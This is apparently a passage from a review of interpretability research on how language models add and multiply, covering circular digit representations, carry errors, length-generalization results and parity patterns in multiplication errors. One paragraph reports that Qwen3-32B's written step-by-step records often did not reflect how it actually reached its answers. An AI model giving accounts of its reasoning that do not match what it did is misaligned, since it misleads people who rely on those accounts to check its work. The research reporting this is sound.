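Wen and colleagues do not test for a Clock, since they neither fit Fourier features nor remove or rotate circles. Their results would look the same whether the model obtained the column sum with a circle of period 10, a lookup table or some other method.

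In Qwen's final layer, 9 and 0 are far apart, which is evidence against a circular representation of the final digit. On a circle of period 10, 9 and 0 are neighbours, so a small error should turn one into the other as easily as it turns 4 into 5. But vectors in the final layer have to match the output vectors of the ten digit tokens, so earlier layers could still represent the digit on a circle.

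A tens digit that is off by one makes the whole number wrong by ten, so these off-by-one errors can be the same size as the off-by-ten errors in GPT-J's single-token sums. Comparing which sums go wrong is more informative, because Qwen's errors cluster where the carry is almost undecided, while GPT-J's low answers were not noticeably more common in sums that require a carry.

Qwen still splits addition into two parts that are broadly similar to those in Claude and GPT-2-XL. It combines an exact residue (the last digit of the column sum) with an approximate size (the carry potential).

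### Numbers longer than those in training

A network that has learned to add should also be able to add longer numbers, since the procedure for each column stays the same. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, October 2026) tests whether better number encodings help language models trained on additions up to a fixed length to solve longer ones. Its encoding resembles FoNE, with circles whose periods are powers of ten, but also includes signals for the number's size and sign.

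In GPT-2 small, the researchers replaced the number tokens with the encoding and used a separate decoder, with access to aligned columns of digits, to produce the answer. In the larger models, they added the encoding to the ordinary tokens and trained the models to make features such as carries easier to read. For Qwen3-0.6B, they also tried Abacus positions, which mark each digit's column.

| Model and longest training numbers | Number format | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
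|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Text | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Circles and columns | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 15 digits | Text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 15 digits | Text and circles | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Text and circles | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Abacus positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

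The circular encodings helped with slightly longer numbers, but accuracy collapsed on numbers a little longer than those. Abacus positions worked best on the longest numbers, which suggests that aligning the columns is a large part of the difficulty.

The collapse probably occurs because longer numbers produce angles that the network never received in training. On a circle of period ten million, all six-digit numbers lie within the first 36 degrees, while an eight-digit number can fall anywhere. Llama and Qwen have an additional limit because the longest period in the default encoding, 10¹², is too short by itself to identify a 15-digit or 20-digit number.

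Barman and colleagues also probed Llama 3.2 1B for residues of the sum. Their training raised the accuracy of reading the last digit from 12.7% to 84.8%, but the model still failed on longer numbers. They conclude that good representations of numbers are not enough for a general procedure. Their results only partly support this. The probes used numbers up to 999, so they do not show that the last digit remained readable in the long sums the model got wrong, and reading the last two digits still succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases.

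Putting the procedure in the prompt did not solve the problem either. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a rule for adding column by column and asked it to record every step, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Accuracy fell from 90% for five-digit numbers to 39% for 35-digit numbers. Even at five digits, only 24 of the 90 correct answers came with a correct record of the steps. As with Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, the model often did not reach its answer by the procedure it wrote down.

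### Errors in multiplication

Multiplication also involves carries, so noisy carry estimates might explain its errors too. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested this in small models on 16,991 problems with numbers of up to four digits. Wen and colleagues' error curve fitted worse than a flat line for products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B. One difference from addition is that the carries are much larger. In 99 × 99, the tens column carries 17, whereas a column in a sum of three numbers never carries more than 2.

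Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the correct digit. Random errors would match its parity about 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share it. In the two highest columns, by contrast, 64% and 85% of errors were off by one.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. Periodic features would allow this. If a model scores digits by adding cosines with periods 2, 5 and 10, the right digit gets 3 points and every other digit of the same parity gets 0.5. Digits one away get 0.12, and the rest get −1 or less. Errors caused by noise should therefore tend to have the right parity. However, a separate parity rule would have the same effect, and the researchers did not examine the model's internal vectors.

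The pattern also does not appear in every model. Parity matched in 69.5% of the tens-column errors in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but only at the chance rate in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Llama and Gemma were much less accurate overall, so their errors may have been closer to guesses.

Juan and colleagues found signs that the larger Gemma 4 12B works out a product's rough size before its exact value. They tested it on multiplying numbers up to 99 by a single digit. A probe based on long waves could estimate the product's size in layers where another probe could not yet identify the exact number.

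In multiplication, the short-period waves of the product overlap with those of a partial product that ends in the same digit, such as 7 × 6 = 42 in 47 × 6 = 282. Swapping these quantities between prompts affected the answer less than in addition, and the layer where swapping had the most effect differed between quantities. The calculation therefore seems to be spread over more of the network.

Carries can also form a ring. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the network stores the incoming carry and predicts the next digit. When plotted, the vectors at these positions lie along a ring, and problems with more distinct carry values cover more of it.
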